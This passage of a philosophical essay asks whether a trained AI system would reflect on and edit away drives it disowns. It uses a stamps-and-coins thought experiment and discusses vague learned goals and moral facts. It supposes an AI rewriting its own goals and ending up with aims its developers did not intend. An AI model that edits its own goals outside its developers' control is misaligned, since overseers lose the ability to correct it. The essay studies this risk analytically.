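This argument assumes that the goal is definite. Training might instead leave a system with a vague goal, such as making people happy, which it learned from examples of people smiling. When it finds out that people also smile from embarrassment, it has to decide whether those smiles count. The facts about smiling may not determine the answer, and different answers could lead to very different behaviour. Learning more could therefore change what such a system pursues, though not necessarily in the way its developers hoped.

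### Drives that an agent disowns

One reply is that a unified agent would examine its drives and remove any it disowned. Many smokers would take a pill that ended their craving, and an AI system might be able to edit itself in a similar way. But an agent needs some standard for judging its drives before it can disown any of them.

A unified reasoner could judge one of its drives by its other desires. Suppose it values stamps and coins equally, and pursuing both will bring it 60 of each, or 120 in all. If removing its desire for coins would bring it 100 stamps and 5 coins, it would lose by the change, since the total would be only 105 by its present values. If the two pursuits interfered so badly that removal would bring it 130 stamps and 5 coins, it would gain, and it might well remove the desire for coins. But it would keep the desire for stamps only because it could satisfy that desire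 more efficiently, and no fact about coins would have shown that they were not worth wanting.

The smoker's case is different because her craving operates outside her judgement of what she wants overall. A fully unified agent has no such drives to disown. Self-editing matters more for a system that is still divided, and the desires that survive depend on which goal controls the editing. The willing addict, who is glad to want his drug, would keep that desire.

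An agent might instead judge a drive by whether its object is good. If there are facts about what is worth wanting, and knowing them would motivate any reasoner, a fully informed agent would stop wanting worthless things. Philosophers dispute both claims. A system could know exactly what people consider good, and predict their moral judgements accurately, without being moved by any of it. If its own judgements of what is good only reflect what it already wants, a system that wants stamps will judge that stamps are good.

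A unified reasoner might also reject a drive because of the drive's origin. But if training produced all of the system's goals, their origin is no reason to reject one and keep another, unless the system already cares about how it acquired them. Developers might try to train it to want whatever they intended it to want. If they succeeded, learning that the reward for stamps had been a mistake would give it a reason to stop collecting stamps. But its wish to follow the developers' intentions would be another final goal learned in training, and training could get that wrong too.
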